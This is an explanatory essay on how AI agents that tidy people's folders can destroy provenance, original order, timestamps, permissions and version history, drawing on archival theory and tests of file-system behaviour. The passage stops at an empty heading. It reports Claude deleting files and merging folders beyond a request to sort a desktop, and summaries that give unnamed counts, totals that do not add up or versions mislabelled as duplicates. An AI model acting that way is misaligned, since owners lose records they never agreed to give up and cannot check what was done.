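# Preserving provenance and record integrity when AI agents reorganize people's documents

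## What are records, and what do AI agents now do to people's files?

Record-keeping is the practice of keeping documents so that people can later rely on them as evidence of what happened. Clerks, archivists and the documents' owners have traditionally filed, renamed and thrown out documents themselves. Software companies now also sell AI agents for this work, which are AI models that use tools to read, move, rename, write and delete files. The owner types a request such as "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date", an example from Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, and the agent can sort hundreds of files into new folders. The new arrangement is often easier to use, but the work can also destroy information that nobody asked the agent to remove, such as where a file came from, which other files the owner kept it with, when it last changed and what its first version contained.

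### Documents, records and what makes a record trustworthy

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used to define a document as recorded information, or an object, that one can treat as a unit. A shopping list and a mortgage deed are both documents by that definition. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), a standard for records management, defines a record more narrowly, as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or to do business. InterPARES Trust's *record [English]*, a glossary entry from an international research project on digital records, defines a record more concretely, as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of a practical activity and sets aside for action or reference.

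Under that second definition, a till receipt at the bottom of a bag is only a document, but it becomes a record once its owner scans it and files it under the job the purchase was for. Filing the receipt doesn't change its contents, so records are hard for an agent to recognize. By reading a file, an agent can usually learn what it is about, but often not whether someone is keeping it as evidence, or of what. Archivists themselves disagree about which documents count as records. InterPARES Trust quotes one of them, Lemieux, as saying that "one person's 'management information' is another person's 'record'".

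Much of what makes a document evidence is in its *metadata*, the data about a file: its name, path (the chain of folders that leads to it), dates, owner, permissions and version history. On a paper letter, the postmark and return address do the same job. People also usually look in metadata for a record's *provenance*, meaning who created or received it, in what activity, and who has held it since. InterPARES Trust's *provenance [English]* covers the people who accumulated, maintained and used the records as well as those who created them, so provenance includes the person who did the filing.

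ISO asks record-keepers to protect four qualities, which the UN Archives glossary defines. One is *integrity*, the quality of being complete and unaltered. A lease with a missing page lacks integrity, and so does a cheque on which someone has changed the amount. Authorized changes don't compromise integrity if they are visible. *Trustworthy Electronic Records*, from Ohio State University Libraries, asks that any later addition be explicitly labelled, as a margin note is when someone dates and initials it.

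*Authenticity* means that one can prove a record is what it purports to be, and that the stated person made it at the stated time. A forged reference letter that nobody has altered since it was printed has integrity but not authenticity. *Reliability* is how completely and accurately a record represents the facts. A mileage log that a driver fills in every evening is much more reliable than one reconstructed from memory at the end of the year, though the reconstructed log is still authentic if it is honestly labelled.

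The fourth quality is *usability*, which means people can find the record, open it and make sense of it. A shoebox of loose receipts has poor usability. Tidying is meant to improve usability, but an agent can tidy very well and still damage the other three qualities.

Hashes and audit trails help people check for damage. A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes, and in practice it changes whenever any byte changes. Someone who receives a holiday photo can compare its hash with that of the copy on the sender's phone to check whether the two are identical. The hash does not depend on the file's name or folder, so it stays the same when the photo is moved or renamed. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered log of each operation on a file, who or what performed it, and the result. A bank statement is a familiar example, because it lists every payment in order and the reader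 can work back to the opening balance. A summary such as "you spent about 400 on travel" may be true, but it leaves out the individual payments needed to do this.

### What the current products do

Automated filing is older than these agents. In November 2021 the storage company Dropbox released a feature called smart move, which suggested a subfolder for each loose file and left the decision to the user. *Putting everything in its right place with ML-powered file organization* (Suen, Liu and Wei, 2023) reports that several users were wary of letting even colleagues move their files. In an early outside test, people accepted about 60% of the suggestions without changes.

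Products now range from such suggestion lists to agents that do the whole job. The table compares three of them as of November 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI model Claude works on folders on the owner's computer. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude navigate and click on websites such as Google Drive. The third product is the file suggestions that Google's model Gemini makes inside Drive.

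| | Claude Cowork on a local folder | Claude in Chrome on Google Drive | Gemini in Google Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans first? | Yes, and the owner can review the approach | Only in the older side panel, or if the prompt asks for a plan | Yes: it produces a list of proposed moves |
| Asks permission? | At each action in Manual mode; much less often in Auto, the new default on most plans | Same modes; Auto is the default in the newer side panel | Always: the owner ticks files, then confirms |
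| Renames files? | Yes, in batches | Yes, on request | No; the owner can rename the proposed folders |
| Deletes files? | Yes, after an explicit prompt | Yes, after an explicit prompt | Google describes no such function |
| Keeps a log? | Session history and a summary | Session history and a summary | Google describes only a confirmation message |

Cowork has changed quickly. Anthropic released it as a preview in January 2026, made it generally available in April and began merging it with ordinary chat in September, according to the company's *Release notes*. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a worked example that uses an earlier model, still says that Cowork runs locally and uploads nothing. The company's current guidance, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, says that sessions run in the cloud and that Anthropic's servers process any local file Claude opens.

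In Auto mode, an automated check reviews Claude's actions in place of the owner. The dangers Anthropic names for it are data exfiltration (sending private data out) and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads). Moving a receipt out of a client's folder is neither, so it would presumably pass the check. The guaranteed prompt before permanent deletion protects files, but Anthropic warns that it does not apply when Claude operates the computer's screen directly, where Claude can also reach files outside the connected folders. Outside Manual mode, Anthropic describes no comparable prompt for renaming, moving or overwriting a file.

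In the worked example, the user asked Claude only to organize a desktop by the contents of the files. Claude sorted more than 180 items into five folders, but it also removed three "empty junk files" and four empty folders and merged some backup folders into Documents. Its summary gives the counts without naming the items. Deleting even an empty folder can lose information, because a name such as "Waiting for signature" would mean something to its owner.

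Anthropic's *Organize files in Google Drive* recommends prompting Claude to show its proposed folders before it moves anything. This instruction matters because in the newer side panel Claude makes no plan for approval, even in Manual mode. The guide's sample report gives a total of 847 sorted files, but the counts in its folder table add up to 816, leaving 31 unaccounted for. Some of these may be among the 23 items that Claude set aside for review.

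In the same report, Claude lists three versions of a budget and two identical copies of a proposal under "Duplicates", and offers to keep only the newest of each. The copies of the proposal are duplicates, and their hashes would match, but the three budgets record how the budget changed. Claude hasn't deleted anything yet and is waiting for an answer, but an owner who trusts the heading will agree to delete the earlier budgets.

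Anthropic has changed its rule on deletion in the browser. At the end of August 2026, its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed permanent deletion among the actions Claude may never take. By mid-November, Anthropic had moved it to the actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode.

Gemini does much less. According to Google's *Let Gemini organize your files*, the owner clicks "Suggest file moves", and Gemini proposes existing or new folders for loose files based on their content and the owner's habits. Gemini moves files only after the owner selects them and confirms. An Undo button in the confirmation message puts the files back, though any new folders stay. This is the most cautious of the three designs, and probably a good one for a few dozen files. But the owner can easily approve a sensible destination without thinking about what the old location meant.

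None of the three gives an individual owner an audit trail by default. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says that sessions in the newer side panel appear in the user's history, as Cowork sessions do, but the user can delete a Cowork task along with its history. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that Anthropic does not keep working files that Claude has not handed back, so a list of old paths that Claude made for its own use would disappear with the session.

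Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can get a fuller record by setting up a stream of events that includes each tool call and whether a person approved it, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The stream is off by default, and it includes the paths of files Claude touched only if administrators also switch on content capture. Enterprise customers can also retrieve session transcripts through a beta feature that Anthropic announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. This answers an objection raised in early 2026 by Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, which explained that the university had switched the product off, mainly because no central log covered it, and also mentioned reports of accidental deletions.

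Anthropic recommends against giving Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, and tells users to back up important files. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension to handle legal documents or contracts. With both tools, the user remains responsible for what Claude does. The reasons for this advice are mostly about security and privacy, but it rules out many of the files a small business would most like someone else to sort.

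### The designer's folder

For example, a self-employed designer might have a working folder called `Studio` that includes six files from a packaging job for a client, Lindqvist Bakery, and from the same year's accounts.

| Path | Last modified | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf` | 14 March 2025, 18:22 | Scanned shop receipt for sample paper; the client's name appears nowhere on it |
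| `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/contract_v2_final.docx` | 3 February 2025, 11:40 | Last draft of the contract, with tracked changes and two comments |
| `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/contract_signed.pdf` | 6 February 2025, 09:15 | The contract as agreed, with both parties' digital signatures |
| `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/RE colour change.eml` | 21 March 2025, 16:03 | Exported email in which the client approves extra work; a proof, `proof_v3.pdf`, is attached |
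| `Studio/Accounts/2025/mileage_2025.xlsx` | 31 December 2025, 17:05 | Monthly mileage totals on the visible sheet; a hidden sheet, `Trips`, lists each journey |
| `Studio/Accounts/2025/invoice_2025-017.pdf` | 4 April 2025, 10:30 | Invoice to the bakery: a readable page, with the same data embedded as XML for accounting software |

On 1 December 2026 the designer connects `Studio` to an agent and types: "tidy this up".

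A reasonable agent might create folders called Receipts, Contracts, Email and Accounts. It might move the scan to `Studio/Receipts/2025/2025-03-14_receipt_paper.pdf`, using the date format Anthropic suggests for batch renaming. It might also offer to remove the draft contract because a newer version exists. The new name is far better than `scan0042.pdf`. The receipt's bytes are unchanged, so its hash still matches.

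But the old folder was the only thing that connected the purchase with the bakery's job. Suen and colleagues found the same pattern at Dropbox, where documents in a folder called Drafts did not have "draft" in their titles because the folder already showed the stage of the work. Archivists call the creator's arrangement of records the original order, and the connection between records of the same activity the archival bond. The receipt's bond with the contract, the email and the job was its file path, which the agent has replaced.

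The designer opens `Studio` and sees four folders with sensible names. Nothing shows where the receipt used to be or which files were once kept together. If the draft contract is gone too, the Contracts folder holds one contract, which looks normal. Nobody made a list of the files before the agent started, so the designer could notice these changes only by remembering the old arrangement.

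## Why do archivists keep records in the order their creator left them?

The agent that tidied the designer's folder sorted six files by document type. European archivists did much the same to whole collections until the 19th century. They took papers that people had kept together because they came from the same work, and regrouped them by topic. They stopped because this destroyed information that nobody could recover, and the rules they adopted instead explain what a file can lose when it leaves its folder.

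### Sorting by subject

The best-known failure happened in Paris, where the French state put the papers of very different bodies into one repository, the Archives nationales, after the Revolution. The holdings included royal charters, the records of courts, abbeys and ministries, and the papers of princes who had fled abroad. Duchein (1983) recounts in *Theoretical Principles and Practical Problems of Respect des fonds in Archival Science* that the first two directors, Armand Camus and Pierre Daunou, treated these holdings as a single mass and split them into five classes: legislative, administrative, judicial, historical and "domanial" (titles to state property). Whatever looked interesting in the other four went into the historical class. Staff then sorted the papers by place, date or reign, and in many cases nobody could later determine where a document had come from.

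Camus and Daunou were following the science of their day, and they assumed that a document was interesting by itself. Duchein compares their scheme to Linnaeus's classification of plants and to early digs at Pompeii, where excavators collected works of art without preserving the context of the find.

Subject schemes also work badly for finding things. Duchein gives the example of an architect's plan, which could go under the name of the architect or that of the building. The designer's receipt could reasonably go under Receipts, Paper, 2025 or the name of the shop. The American archivist Schellenberg wrote in *Archival Principles of Arrangement* (1961) that nobody can settle the list of subjects before analysing nearly all the papers, and that even a careful list usually leaves some papers that fit nowhere.

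On 24 April 1841 the French Interior Ministry sent the archivists of the *départements* (the French counterpart of counties) a circular by one of its officials, Natalis de Wailly. He told them to group documents by *fonds*, meaning everything that comes from one body, institution, family or individual. Papers that merely mention an institution do not belong in its fonds. Archivists call this rule *respect des fonds*. De Wailly told critics that with any other system "one runs a great risk of not knowing where to find a document". Horsman's *The Last Dance of the Phoenix* shows that archivists in many parts of Europe had already stopped mixing papers of different origins because keeping them separate made their daily work easier.

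### Two rules of unequal strength

The circular kept each creator's papers separate, but it did not require archivists to preserve the order within each fonds. In 1881, the Prussian State Archives issued regulations requiring staff to keep official papers in the originating office's order and with its labels. In 1898, three Dutch archivists, Samuel Muller, Johan Feith and Robert Fruin, made respect for the original organization a general rule in their *Manual for the Arrangement and Description of Archives*, usually called the Dutch Manual.

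Douglas (2013), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Original Order*, describes letters between Muller and another archivist, van Riemsdijk, who wanted to keep the clerks' physical arrangement. Muller thought the order should follow the structure of the administration, whether or not the clerks' filing did. Muller's view went into the Manual, so its principle of original order allowed archivists to move papers from where the clerks had filed them. For years this led archivists to rearrange papers to match how they believed an office had worked.

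Schellenberg's 1961 article states the two rules separately. The principle of provenance requires archivists to keep records from different sources apart. The principle of original order requires them to keep records in the order that people originally gave them. If the designer shared a computer with a partner who ran a separate business, putting both people's invoices in one folder would violate provenance, while re-sorting the files inside `Packaging` would violate only original order.

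Schellenberg called provenance "basic and inflexible" but saw original order as mainly a matter of convenience, which an archivist could set aside to make records easier to use. The US National Archives had done this with a set of old climate reports, because in their original order nobody could tell what data existed for a given place. The archivists took the bound volumes apart and sorted the reports by place and date, but they did not mix reports produced by different agencies.

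Schellenberg's idea of provenance covers the activity a record came from as well as the person or body. He imagines a well-known writer who also held political office and had business interests, and who kept separate papers for each. If an archivist merges them into one chronological file, their value as a record of each activity "cannot be recaptured". Moving the receipt from `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging` to `Receipts/2025` is a small merger of this kind, so it breaks the stronger rule even though all six files belong to one person.

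### The archival bond

Giorgio Cencetti, an Italian archivist, explained in *Sull'archivio come «universitas rerum»* (1937) why the original order matters for records and hardly at all for books. The books in a library each have their own author and purpose, and the owner chooses to bring them together. The papers in an archive were never independent, because each was a means of getting something done. A letter belongs with the letters before and after it, and a court's judgment with the summons and the trial papers. Dividing a library makes it less useful, but in Cencetti's view dividing an archive destroys it and leaves a collection of manuscripts.

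He counted the papers of lawyers, traders and even social clubs as archives. He deliberately left tidiness out of his definition because an archive in occasional disorder is still an archive, so `Studio` would qualify.

The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *archival bond* credits Cencetti with the concept of a bond between records of the same activity, citing a 1939 article. Duranti and Guercio (1997), in *Research Issues in Archival Bond*, treat this bond as a necessary part of every record. In their view, a document becomes a record only when someone relates it to other records. Identical documents can therefore be different records.

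Horsman's *Dirty Hands* describes a case where the creator's order mattered. The Dutch town of Dordrecht kept its medieval charters in two places in the town hall, the Iron Cupboard and the Room of the Orphan Masters, and some charters existed in both. In the early 20th century the town's archivist, van Dalen, was following the Dutch Manual. He saw no system in this arrangement, so he merged the two collections and put the matching charters together.

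Horsman worked out what the old arrangement had shown about how the charters were kept and used, which a reader could not learn from their text. The Iron Cupboard had twelve locks, and only the heads of the guilds held the keys. People opened it perhaps once a century, and its charters still have their seals. When the town needed a charter in court, it used the duplicates in the other room, many of which have broken or missing seals. During a period of conflict between the guilds and the town council, about 90% of the charters that probably belonged in the cupboard were somewhere else because the council didn't have the keys.

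An agent that deletes duplicates by comparing hashes goes further than van Dalen, who kept every charter. Suppose the designer had saved the bakery's invoice in both the client's folder and `Accounts`. The bytes are the same, but the copy in the client's folder shows that the packaging job was billed, and the copy in `Accounts` shows that the designer counted the income in that year's accounts.

In the passages that InterPARES Trust quotes, Duranti also treats the bond as part of the record and context (such as the law, the organization and its procedures) as external to it. This is a strong claim, and partly a matter of definition. The receipt proves that someone bought paper wherever it is filed, but its old location also shows what the paper was for.

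In the old folder, `scan0042.pdf` is next to a contract that both parties had signed by 6 February 2025 and an email of 21 March in which the client approves extra work. The scan dates from 14 March. A reader can infer that the designer bought the paper for the bakery, probably after the contract and at least a week before the client approved the extra work. This would matter if they later disagreed about whether the paper was part of the extra work. In `Receipts/2025`, the same scan could relate to any client, or to none.

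With paper, the bond is implicit in where a document sits, and moving the document often leaves marks. Horsman's students at Dordrecht used the rope holes in old papers to work out how documents had passed from one series to another. A file path is only a string of characters, and a program can replace it without leaving a visible sign of the old one. Duranti therefore argues, in a 2010 encyclopedia article that InterPARES Trust quotes, that in digital systems people must state the bond explicitly in the metadata.

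Duranti and Guercio propose a "record profile" for this, an annotation that stays attached to the record for its whole life. For the receipt, a single line would do: "sample paper, Lindqvist packaging job". Hardly anyone writes such a line, because the folder already shows which job the receipt belongs to, but that information is lost if something moves the file.

### Is there an original order to keep?

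Many archivists doubt that these rules suit personal papers. The Prussian rule assumed a registry, an office where clerks filed each paper as it came in. Meehan's *Rethinking Original Order and Personal Records* describes archivists finding a box of loose, unlabeled items, a box that a later owner arranged neatly for donation, and a box that earlier archive staff alphabetized. In the 1970s Graeme Powell argued, in Douglas's summary, that people rarely file consistently and often do it only just before giving their papers away. Others objected to preserving bad filing. Horsman reports that Adolf Brenneke, who directed the Prussian Privy Archive in the 1930s, thought archivists should improve on the work of unskilled clerks.

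Schellenberg partly agreed that an arrangement can reveal what its creator thought. Thomas Jefferson showed his opinion of a biography of Patrick Henry by cataloguing it under fiction, but a filing clerk's odd choices usually show only that the clerk did not understand the system.

Chris Hurley, whom Meehan quotes, replied to Powell that an archaeologist follows the rules of excavation even when the site is a rubbish heap instead of a planned tomb. Which items lay together is informative even if nobody planned the arrangement. The papers of the Canadian writer Alice Munro support him to some extent. They reached the University of Calgary in a trunk and a suitcase, with a warning from Munro that "The disorder is total", but the archivist Jean Tener found some complete manuscripts still together. According to Douglas, Tener then spent more than a year working out the order of the other drafts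 from page numbers, types of paper and ink, and the names of characters. The receipt contains few clues like these, so a person or an AI trying to work out which documents it was kept with would have little more than a date and a shop.

The objection seems right for some folders and wrong for others. A browser puts most files in a Downloads folder, so their location means very little. But someone had to choose `Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging`. An agent that treats the two alike will either preserve a lot of clutter or destroy evidence of that choice.

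Even when records have an order, it may be unclear whose it is. Douglas interviewed thirteen Canadian archivists and librarians who work with literary papers. Together they described many kinds of order as in some way original, including the contents of filing cabinets, piles on the floor, the order in which someone packed the boxes, and arrangements that others made after the author's death. Meehan proposes using original order as a framework for asking which activities produced the records and who has handled them since, even when no arrangement survives. She also cites Tom Nesmith, who prefers the term "received order" because an archive receives a snapshot of one moment.

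A later arrangement can also be mistaken for an earlier one. Horsman once watched an archivist discover that the numbers on a set of containers matched the codes in the office's original register. But the numbers came from a budget system introduced five decades later, and someone had mistakenly rearranged the whole fonds. The same could easily happen in `Studio`, where a second agent that found `Receipts/2025` would have no reason to doubt that the designer had set it up.

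Digital files raise a different problem because they can have several orders at once. Galloway (2010) points out in *Order As Received* that a computer may scatter the pieces of a file across a disk, and that the folder tree is only a representation. The user can list the same files by name or by date without moving them. Zhang (2012), in *Original Order in Digital Archives*, found varied structures and relationships among the records in three digital archiving projects in Britain, Canada and the United States. Niu (2014), in *Original order in the digital world*, extends the concept to the relations between a record's copies, versions and metadata. By that definition, the link between the designer's draft contract and the signed one is also part of the order.

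Roberto Guarasci takes this argument furthest, asking whether the archival bond in digital systems is just one of many ways to display the data. Valacchi (2026), in *Many-to-many*, finds the question convincing and redescribes the bond as a set of metadata that helps to guarantee integrity and traceability. But Valacchi keeps the concept because it still distinguishes an archive from a collection.

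Because a computer can list files in many orders, there is reason to leave them where they are. A sheet of paper can be in only one place, so an archivist who wanted a new physical arrangement had to break up the old one. A computer can list every receipt from 2025, or sort them by date, whenever someone asks, while each stays in its client's folder. But it cannot work out from a receipt that the designer once filed it with the bakery's job, so the designer's order is the one most worth keeping.

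### Order as received

Galloway would address these problems by preserving the "order as received". She objects that archivists usually restore what they take to be the original order, often weed out duplicates, and keep no record of exactly what they changed, so researchers cannot recover the earlier state. She would instead keep digital files in the folder tree they arrived in, without assuming that the tree is meaningless. Archivists, authors and users could then add other arrangements as virtual orders that point to the same files.

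An archivist has two main ways to preserve files as they were received. One is to make a disk image, an exact copy of everything on the disk. The other is to bundle the files with a utility such as `tar`, which also keeps the folder tree, permissions and modification dates. In both cases, Galloway recommends storing the resulting file, along with data for checking that it hasn't changed, before extracting anything from it. A disk image can also include deleted files that the owner never meant anyone to see, so she expects archives to need fuller consent from donors.

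Preserving the received order avoids much of the argument about what counts as original. The archivist doesn't have to decide whether that order is the creator's own, or whether it is any good. The record shows only how the files were arranged when they arrived, and later readers can judge what that means. Preserving the received order won't recover an order that someone had already destroyed, and a messy collection stays hard to use until somebody builds a second arrangement.

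Archivists had the idea of laying a new order over the original one before they had digital files. Holmes (1964), writing about the US National Archives, said that archivists could rearrange records on paper, meaning in lists and descriptions, as much as they liked, but that these arrangements could only supplement the physical order, not replace it. Douglas describes how the archivist who processed the papers of the Canadian writer Douglas Coupland kept them as close as possible to the physical order in which they arrived and laid an archival order over it. On a computer, links or tags can provide this overlay.

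### Files that are still in use

All of these rules are for people who look after records that someone else has finished with, so they don't stop the designer from reorganizing `Studio`. Original order is usually defined as the order that the creator established, so if the designer moves a folder, the result is the new original order. In another passage that InterPARES Trust quotes, Duranti describes the bond as growing until the activity that produces the records is complete. Cencetti did suggest that the state forbid private owners to destroy or split up their archives, but this was a proposal for future legislation, and it covered archives that deserved study, not a freelancer's everyday records.

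On the other hand, many files on a working computer are no longer in use. The designer invoiced the bakery in April 2025 and finished that year's mileage log on 31 December. By December 2026, the designer is probably keeping these files only for reference or in case someone asks for proof. Schellenberg complained that US government agencies often rearranged their files at this stage, after they had stopped using them but before archivists received them. Official historians often did this, sorting the files by the topics they were writing about. A request to tidy up will tend to affect the same kind of files, because finished jobs look like clutter.

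Who rearranges the files also matters. When the designer moves the receipt, they usually know where it was and why, and can add the client's name to the file or decide that the connection no longer matters. The new location also shows something about how the designer works. An agent that sorts by content has only the text of the receipt, which does not mention the bakery. The folder it picks shows how an AI model classifies receipts, but anyone who opens `Studio` later will probably assume the designer filed the receipt there. After almost two years, even the designer may not remember where it used to be.

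The designer did authorize the change by saying "Tidy this up," and a human assistant might have created the same four folders and done the same damage. But the designer didn't know what the old arrangement recorded, and so had no chance to weigh its loss. Integrity also requires authorized changes to be visible, and nothing in the new folders shows that the files were rearranged.

The archivists' rule therefore doesn't forbid an agent to rearrange an owner's files. Galloway's more modest version still applies, so the agent should record the existing order before changing it, especially when it doesn't know what the order means. For the designer's six files, a list of the old paths would take up a few hundred characters. Schellenberg's distinction also suggests that changing the order of the files inside `Packaging` would usually do little harm, but that the agent should ask the designer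 before taking the receipt out of that folder.

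## What is lost when an agent renames, moves, copies or converts a file?

A list of old paths would let the designer put all six files back where they were, but it wouldn't restore everything. A computer keeps a lot of information about a file outside its contents, and ordinary commands change or drop some of it. How much is lost depends on the command and on where the file ends up. Two agents could build the same four folders in `Studio`, and one could leave the dates readable while the other made it look as though the designer had created all six files on 1 December 2026.

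### Dates

Windows, macOS and Linux keep up to four dates for each file: when it was created, when its contents last changed, when it was last read, and when its metadata last changed. File managers mostly show the created and modified dates.

What happens to these dates depends largely on whether the file stays on the same *volume*, a disk or part of a disk that the computer manages as a unit, such as a laptop's internal drive or a USB stick. Moving a file within a volume only changes the entry for its name and folder, but to move it to another volume, the computer has to copy the file and then delete the original.

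*Reconstructing Timelines* (Bouma, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) compared each test file's dates before and after a file operation in Windows versions from XP to 11. *A systematic approach to understanding MACB timestamps on Unix-like systems* (Thierry and Müller, 2022) reported similar tests on Linux and macOS.

| Operation | Windows | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename, or move within a volume | Created and modified dates stay | Both stay | Both stay |
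| Move to another volume | Both stay | Modified date stays, created date is new | Both stay |
| Plain copy | Modified date stays, created date is new | Both are new | Both are new |

On Linux and macOS, a plain copy means running `cp` without options. According to GNU's *cp* manual, the usual Linux version preserves dates only on request. Thierry and Müller found that a file-copying library behind some Linux file managers keeps the modified date, so dragging a file can give a different result from running `cp`. They tested an old macOS release with an older disk format, so current Macs may differ in detail.

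If an agent copies the designer's receipt on Windows, the copy has a created date of 1 December 2026 and a modified date of 14 March 2025. An examiner can tell from this odd order that the file is a copy. If an agent on Linux uses plain `cp` and deletes the original, both dates are 1 December 2026. Unless the scanner wrote a date inside the PDF, only the text of the receipt would show that the purchase came before the client's email of 21 March 2025.

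On Linux and macOS, moving the receipt out of `Packaging` also changes that folder's modified date, so the designer can no longer use that date to tell when someone last added or removed a file.

In the forum thread *File.ctime got reset when note properties were edited using Claude Code*, a user of the note-taking program Obsidian describes having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rename two properties in about 53 notes on Windows. Afterwards, all the notes showed that day as their creation date, which broke the user's lists of notes by year. The original dates survived only because the user had also kept them in a property inside each note.

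Claude attributed the change in the created date to the way its software opens files on Windows. That explanation doesn't fit well with tests by Bouma and colleagues, in which neither an ordinary edit nor copying one file over another changed the created date, so the cause remains unclear.

Windows can also give a file the wrong created date. When a program deletes or renames a file, Windows remembers its created date for about 15 seconds and gives it to any new file created with the same name in the same folder. This is useful when a program saves a document by replacing the file, but Windows doesn't check that the new file is a version of the old one. If an agent renames `budget.xlsx` to `budget_old.xlsx` and immediately writes a new `budget.xlsx`, the new file gets the old one's created date. This is more likely to happen with scripts because people rarely make both changes that quickly.

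Examiners can sometimes use a file's dates to work out what was done to it. Windows keeps a second, hidden set of dates for each file, and when someone renames the file or moves it within a volume, Windows copies the previous values of the main set into the hidden set. *File system ops effects on MFT records* (2014), a post on the forensics blog Windows Incident Response, shows this happening after a single rename command.

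Bouma and colleagues use such patterns to list every sequence of operations that could have produced a file's current dates. But renames and moves leave the same pattern, a second rename overwrites the hidden set of dates, and the dates don't include the old name. The examiner needs the change journal to find it, a Windows log that includes the old and new names of renamed files. The journal has a limited size, so Windows eventually discards old entries.

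### Download addresses

When someone downloads a file, the browser often attaches a note of where it came from. On Windows, this note is called the "Mark of the Web". *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) explains that the note can include the web address unless the user was browsing privately, and that Outlook also marks attachments saved to disk. Digital Detective's *Forensic Analysis of the Zone.Identifier Stream* lists fields for the file's address and the page that linked to it. If the designer downloaded `contract_signed.pdf` from a signing service, the mark could identify the service.

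The mark survives a copy to another disk that uses NTFS, the standard Windows format. According to the blog text/plain (2016), Windows drops it when someone copies the file to a disk that can't store the mark, such as many USB sticks. A file that an agent downloads with the command-line tool `curl` never gets the mark.

Macs store the address a file was downloaded from, along with its Finder tags, in *extended attributes*, which are metadata kept separately from the file's data. The Eclectic Light Company's *The secret life of the xattr* (2026) explains that a file keeps these attributes when it moves within a volume, may lose some when copied to another volume, and loses them all when copied to network storage over NFS. On FAT and exFAT disks, macOS can preserve them in hidden companion files, which an agent could easily delete as clutter.

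The rules also depend on why the file is copied. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which extended attributes does macOS Tahoe preserve?* (2025) reports that the download address survives an ordinary copy or a backup, but not sharing or exporting. Programs that bypass the standard file operations may not follow these rules.

Two versions of the same command can preserve different metadata, and an agent may not know which version it is running. A Mac user reported to GNU that Apple's `mv` kept an extended attribute when moving a file between volumes, whereas GNU's `mv` lost it without warning. The GNU manual, as quoted by Accidental Developer, says that `mv` always tries to copy these attributes.

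A Mac's download history is easier to recover than most of this metadata. According to *Quarantine Events*, a guide for forensic examiners, macOS records download addresses and times in a central database and keeps them there even after someone deletes the file.

### Permissions and versions in cloud drives

In a cloud drive, a file's folder often determines who can open it. Google's *Moving content from Drive shared folders* explains that when someone moves a file out of a shared folder, Drive removes the old folder's permissions from the file and adds the new folder's. People the owner shared the file with directly keep their access.

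Suppose `Studio` is on Google Drive, the bakery can open `Clients/Lindqvist`, and an accountant can open `Receipts`. Moving the scan hides it from the bakery and shows it to the accountant, which is probably harmless. Moving the bakery's contract into a folder that another client can open would be much worse. To fix this, the designer would have to use a folder with limited access, because Google stopped allowing users to restrict single files inside shared folders on 22 September 2025, according to Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025). The old permissions were also evidence of who had been able to read the contract.

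Google warns users before they move a file from a shared folder to their own drive, but the owner may not see the warning if an agent moves the file. Drive keeps a better log than most laptops. According to Google's *Check activity & file versions*, Drive's activity panel shows who renamed or moved a file, but an agent working in the owner's browser would presumably appear there as the owner.

According to the same page, Drive may delete an old version of a PDF, image or other non-Google file after 30 days, or once there are 100 newer versions, unless someone marks it "Keep forever". An owner may therefore have only a month to notice an agent's mistake and undo it using version history.

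Microsoft's *Move or copy files in SharePoint* says that "Move to" transfers a document's version history, while "Copy to" transfers only the latest version. An agent that copied every file, checked the copies and then deleted the originals would therefore discard every earlier version in SharePoint, although the same procedure is a sensible precaution on a local disk if the copies keep their dates.

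Moving a file in cloud storage can also lose information. According to Microsoft's *Move files and folders between OneDrive and SharePoint*, a file from a library with a "Priority" column loses its priority if the new library has no such column. It may also lose old versions if the new library keeps fewer, though Microsoft displays a warning first. In Google Drive, a move can change who owns the file. Hope College's *How file access works in shared drives* explains that people who move a file into a drive that belongs to an organization remain listed as its creator but no longer own it.

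### Links between files

Links often depend on a file's location. University System of New Hampshire's *M365* warns that sharing links from OneDrive, Microsoft's personal cloud storage, stop working as soon as someone moves the file to SharePoint. On a local disk, a page layout usually stores the paths of its images, and a spreadsheet may use a path to pull figures from another spreadsheet. If an agent moves one file without the other, the link can break, and the owner may not notice until they next open the layout.

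Copying a symbolic link, a small file that contains the path of another file, can also lose that path. According to GNU's manual, `cp` normally follows the link when copying a single file, so the result is an independent copy of the target, with no record of where the target was.

People also refer to files by name. In its email, the bakery approved a proof called `proof_v3.pdf`. If an agent renames the designer's separate copy to `lindqvist_packaging_proof.pdf`, a reader would have to compare the two files to learn that the bakery approved this version.

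### What a matching hash leaves out

An agent can check a move by computing each file's hash before and after. The table shows the result for the receipt if the agent moves and renames it in one step on a Windows laptop at 10:00 on 1 December 2026. The scanner is assumed to have saved the file directly to the folder, and the hash is invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Path | `Studio/Clients/Lindqvist/Packaging/scan0042.pdf` | `Studio/Receipts/2025/2025-03-14_receipt_paper.pdf` |
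| Created | 14 March 2025, 18:22 | 14 March 2025, 18:22 |
| Modified | 14 March 2025, 18:22 | 14 March 2025, 18:22 |
| Metadata changed | 14 March 2025, 18:22 | 1 December 2026, 10:00 |
| Hash | `7d1f…c3a8` | `7d1f…c3a8` |

A matching hash shows that a file's contents haven't changed, but the hash doesn't cover the file's name, folder, dates, permissions or extended attributes. The check would still pass if an agent put a receipt in another client's folder or named it `2024-03-14_parking.pdf`.

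If an agent swaps the names of two clients' invoices, comparing the full set of file hashes from before and after won't reveal the swap, because the set is unchanged. To catch it, someone has to check each file's path and hash against a manifest, a list of paths and hashes recorded before the change.

A matching hash rules out damage to the contents, which is why lawyers use hashes to certify copies. It can also help the designer find a renamed file, if an old list includes its hash. But the Library of Congress blog post *Respect Des Bits*, which applies the archivists' rules to digital files, treats the surrounding files and folders as part of the evidence, and a file's hash doesn't cover them.

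### A new name is a claim

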